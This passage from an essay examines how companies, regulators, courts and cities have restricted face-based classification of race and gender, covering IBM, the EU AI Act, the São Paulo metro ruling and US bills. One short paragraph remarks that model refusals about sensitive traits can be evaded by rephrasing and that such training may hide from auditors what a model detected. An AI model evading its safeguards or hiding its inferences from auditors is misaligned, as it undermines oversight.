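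IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the company's exit from facial recognition in a letter to Congress in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that this was the boldest such move yet by a large technology company. IBM (2020) wrote that it no longer offered "general purpose" recognition or analysis software. This software included the kind of gender classifier that *Gender Shades* had tested. Existing customers would still get support, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

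Three years later IBM signed a contract with the British Home Office to develop a national biometrics platform, as Wilding revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The £54.7 million deal covers immigration control, passports, visas and police investigations, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International criticised the deal in WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023).

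IBM's defence may be literally correct, because software built for one government is not a general-purpose product. But the letter objected to surveillance and racial profiling, and police and border agencies are the customers whose use of the software is most likely to raise those concerns. IBM's refusal ended a product anyone could buy but left the company free to supply the kind of institution Hassein worries about most.

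### What AI companies allow

A general AI model that accepts pictures can do much of what these products did, so its maker has to decide whether the model should answer questions about someone's race or gender. The maker can write a rule for its customers, train the model to decline, or do both.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbids customers to use its Claude models in systems that infer people's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. The policy's wording closely follows that of the EU's AI Act, which also leaves out gender. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy is less specific. It prohibits classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes.

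OpenAI has also trained models to refuse questions about sensitive traits such as a pictured person's race, as its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes. These refusals work against casual users but can fail if someone rephrases the request. They offer no protection if a customer downloads another company's model and runs it privately.

Training a model never to write "Black woman" might not stop its salary advice from varying with a person's face. The training could also make it harder for an auditor to find out what the model had detected by questioning it.

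### The European ban on inferring race

The European Union has gone further than any of these companies by making some classification illegal, whoever supplies the software. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits selling or using a biometric categorisation system that sorts individual people in order to infer any of the following:

- race
- political opinions
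- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories using biometric data, such as images of their faces. The act's definition excludes systems that are a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that shows shoppers how glasses would look on them. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

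The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets. Researchers who follow the privacy rules on sensitive data can therefore label photographs by race to check whether a program works equally well for everyone. The table shows how these rules apply to five cases.

| Use | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A shop camera estimates each customer's race to choose an advertisement | Yes | It infers race from individual faces |
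| An app estimates from a selfie whether someone is gay | Yes | Sexual orientation is on the list |
| The Berlin machine estimates a passenger's gender | No | Gender is not on the list |
| A lender estimates applicants' race from surnames and addresses | No | Names and addresses are not biometric data |
| A researcher sorts lawfully acquired portraits by race to test for bias | No | The labelling exception covers it |

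The exception also mentions categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement", and how much this permits is unclear. The act's introduction gives the harmless example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, but a police force that filtered lawfully acquired footage by apparent race could argue that it was doing the same kind of sorting. If courts accepted that argument, the ban would be weakest in policing, where Black critics of face recognition most want a strong ban.

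A general AI model is another difficult case. Selling the model probably doesn't break the ban, because its maker did not build it to sort people by race, but a business that uses it to do so could be breaking the ban.

### The campaign to ban gender recognition

Gender's absence from the list was a defeat for a campaign to make the EU prohibit automated recognition of both gender and sexual orientation. All Out, Access Now and Reclaim Your Face (a coalition of European groups that oppose biometric mass surveillance) began the campaign in April 2021, shortly before the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act.

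The European Commission's draft AI Act only required operators of biometric categorisation systems to tell people that they were being classified. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, with gender as one of its examples. The text it agreed with the EU's governments in December 2023 kept sexual orientation but dropped gender.

The campaign therefore got half of what it asked for, although many other groups were pressing for similar bans and nobody can say how much this one contributed. The final list resembles the list of sensitive data in EU privacy law, which also leaves out gender. Such a list protects people from the exposure of private information, but it does not address the complaint that a machine should not decide someone's gender at all.

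The EU's AI Act still covers gender classifiers. Operators have to tell people when they use them, and systems that infer protected characteristics from biometric data count as high-risk, which should bring testing and documentation requirements. But the 2026 reform postponed the high-risk rules, so the disclosure requirement applies first.

### The doors of the São Paulo metro

Campaigners against gender recognition had more success in a Brazilian court. In April 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, introduced platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. Software estimated the gender, age group and emotion of passengers looking at the screens, so advertisers could learn who saw their advertisements and how they reacted.

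The consumer group IDEC sued in August 2018, and within weeks a judge ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off while the case continued. Access Now later supported IDEC's case with an expert opinion. ViaQuatro argued that the system identified nobody and stored no pictures, but in May 2021 the court ruled that the company had violated passengers' rights by capturing their images for commercial purposes without telling them or getting their consent. It ordered ViaQuatro to pay 100,000 reais, then about $19,000, and an appeal court raised this to 500,000 reais in 2023.

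This refusal shut down a working system, even though the software only classified faces and never matched them to names. A rule that protected people only from being identified would not have covered that software.

The ruling was narrower than a ban on gender recognition, because ViaQuatro could in principle bring the cameras back with passengers' consent. It may still amount to a ban on a crowded platform, where the company would need consent from every passenger whose face the camera could see. The same reasoning would not stop a clothing shop from offering a gender-detecting mirror that customers switched on themselves.

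### American cities and Congress

Most American bans target facial recognition, so they are less useful against classifiers. San Francisco passed the first major one in May 2019. Its ordinance stops city departments, including the police, from using software that identifies or verifies people by their faces, so a program that only estimates gender seems to fall outside it. Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a ban a few weeks later that also covers "capturing information about an individual" from their face, which is broad enough to include race or gender. Johnson and colleagues praise Somerville for banning the technology before it was in use, since a city then has nothing to dismantle.

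Refusal can also work on the scale of a building. Johnson and colleagues' cases include Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex where tenants organised against their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance. The landlord dropped the plan in 2019.

City bans on facial recognition have reduced official use without reliably ending it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police in neighbouring areas to run searches for them, despite bans in both cities. The next year it reported that police in New Orleans had been getting live alerts from a private camera network, despite city restrictions on the technology. In these cases an organisation outside the city's rules ran the searches, much as federal agents did when they scanned faces in Minneapolis.

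A federal law could close some of those gaps. Senator Edward Markey and four other Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) sets out what it would do:

- Federal agencies could not use systems that identify people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics, unless Congress later passed a law allowing it.
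- States and cities would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants.
- Courts could not admit information that an agency had collected in breach of the act.
- People could sue over unlawful use of their biometric data.

Much of the sponsors' case rests on wrongful arrests and on higher error rates for Black, Brown and Asian people. Better software could address those problems, but it would not resolve the sponsors' objection to agents tracking immigrants and protesters. The bill might stop an agency from estimating race or gender without identifying anyone, depending on how courts read its definitions.

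The bill is not law, and its history is discouraging. Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020) reported that the first version followed Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan. That version never left committee, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021). The 2021 version also died in committee, according to Gizmodo, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2023. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

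Some of the same lawmakers have also introduced a narrower bill. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act would ban only the two main immigration enforcement agencies from using face recognition and make them delete the data they have collected, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Pramila Jayapal's office. The bill covers the agencies behind the Minnesota scans, but police forces could keep using face recognition.

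### Does withdrawal leave the field to others?

If only cautious companies withdraw, their customers may go to less scrupulous ones. Microsoft could at least have vetted the buyers of its gender classifier, as it now does for face recognition, whereas a rival might sell to anyone.

Whether this makes withdrawal a mistake depends on how many customers switch and how much more harm they do afterwards. Let h be the average harm per customer while the cautious company stays in the market, r the average harm per customer at its rival, and s the share of customers who switch. Withdrawal reduces harm if:

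s × r < h

Suppose a rival company asks its customers no questions, so each does twice as much harm as a customer of the more cautious company. Withdrawal by the cautious company then helps if fewer than half of its customers switch to the rival. If the two companies are equally careless, withdrawal helps as long as some customers stop using the technology instead of switching. Microsoft did not say in its announcement how many customers used the gender feature or where they went, so nobody can fill in these numbers for the most important case.

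Substitutes are easy to find. Amazon still offers gender classification in its face-analysis service, and anyone can download DeepFace. Dave Haynes, who covers the advertising-screen industry, noted in *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* (2022) that companies serving the industry commonly marketed age and gender detection, but he hadn't known that Microsoft sold it. If Microsoft was a minor supplier there, its departure didn't end gender-targeted advertising or shift much business to other suppliers.

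Predictive policing provides stronger evidence for the objection. After cities such as Palo Alto dropped PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others. It changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles stopped using the program, and SoundThinking, another police supplier, later acquired its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues call this "reincarnation". These refusals came from customers, however, and a vendor that shuts down its own product at least removes that version from the market.

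A withdrawal may also influence other companies. When Google removed its labels in 2020, VentureBeat asked Microsoft and Amazon whether they would do the same. Microsoft retired its gender feature two years later, and Amazon kept its own. Google may have influenced Microsoft, but the 2019 audit of all the main services could have influenced both. Similarly, soon after IBM's exit, Amazon paused sales to police for a year and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. Yet American police and immigration agencies kept using face recognition from other suppliers, including NEC, which makes the app that agents used in Minnesota.

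The objection is therefore strong where the buyer is determined and well funded, as governments usually are. It is weaker for casual uses. A programmer who adds gender to a customer profile because a cloud service returns it automatically may not look for another supplier when the service stops returning it.

A law that binds every supplier largely avoids the problem within its own territory. The relevant policies that Johnson and colleagues identified all banned using a technology, not developing it, so a vendor that lost one city as a customer could sell to another. Article 5(1)(g) also bans sales within the EU, but a European company can still develop a race classifier and sell it to a government elsewhere.
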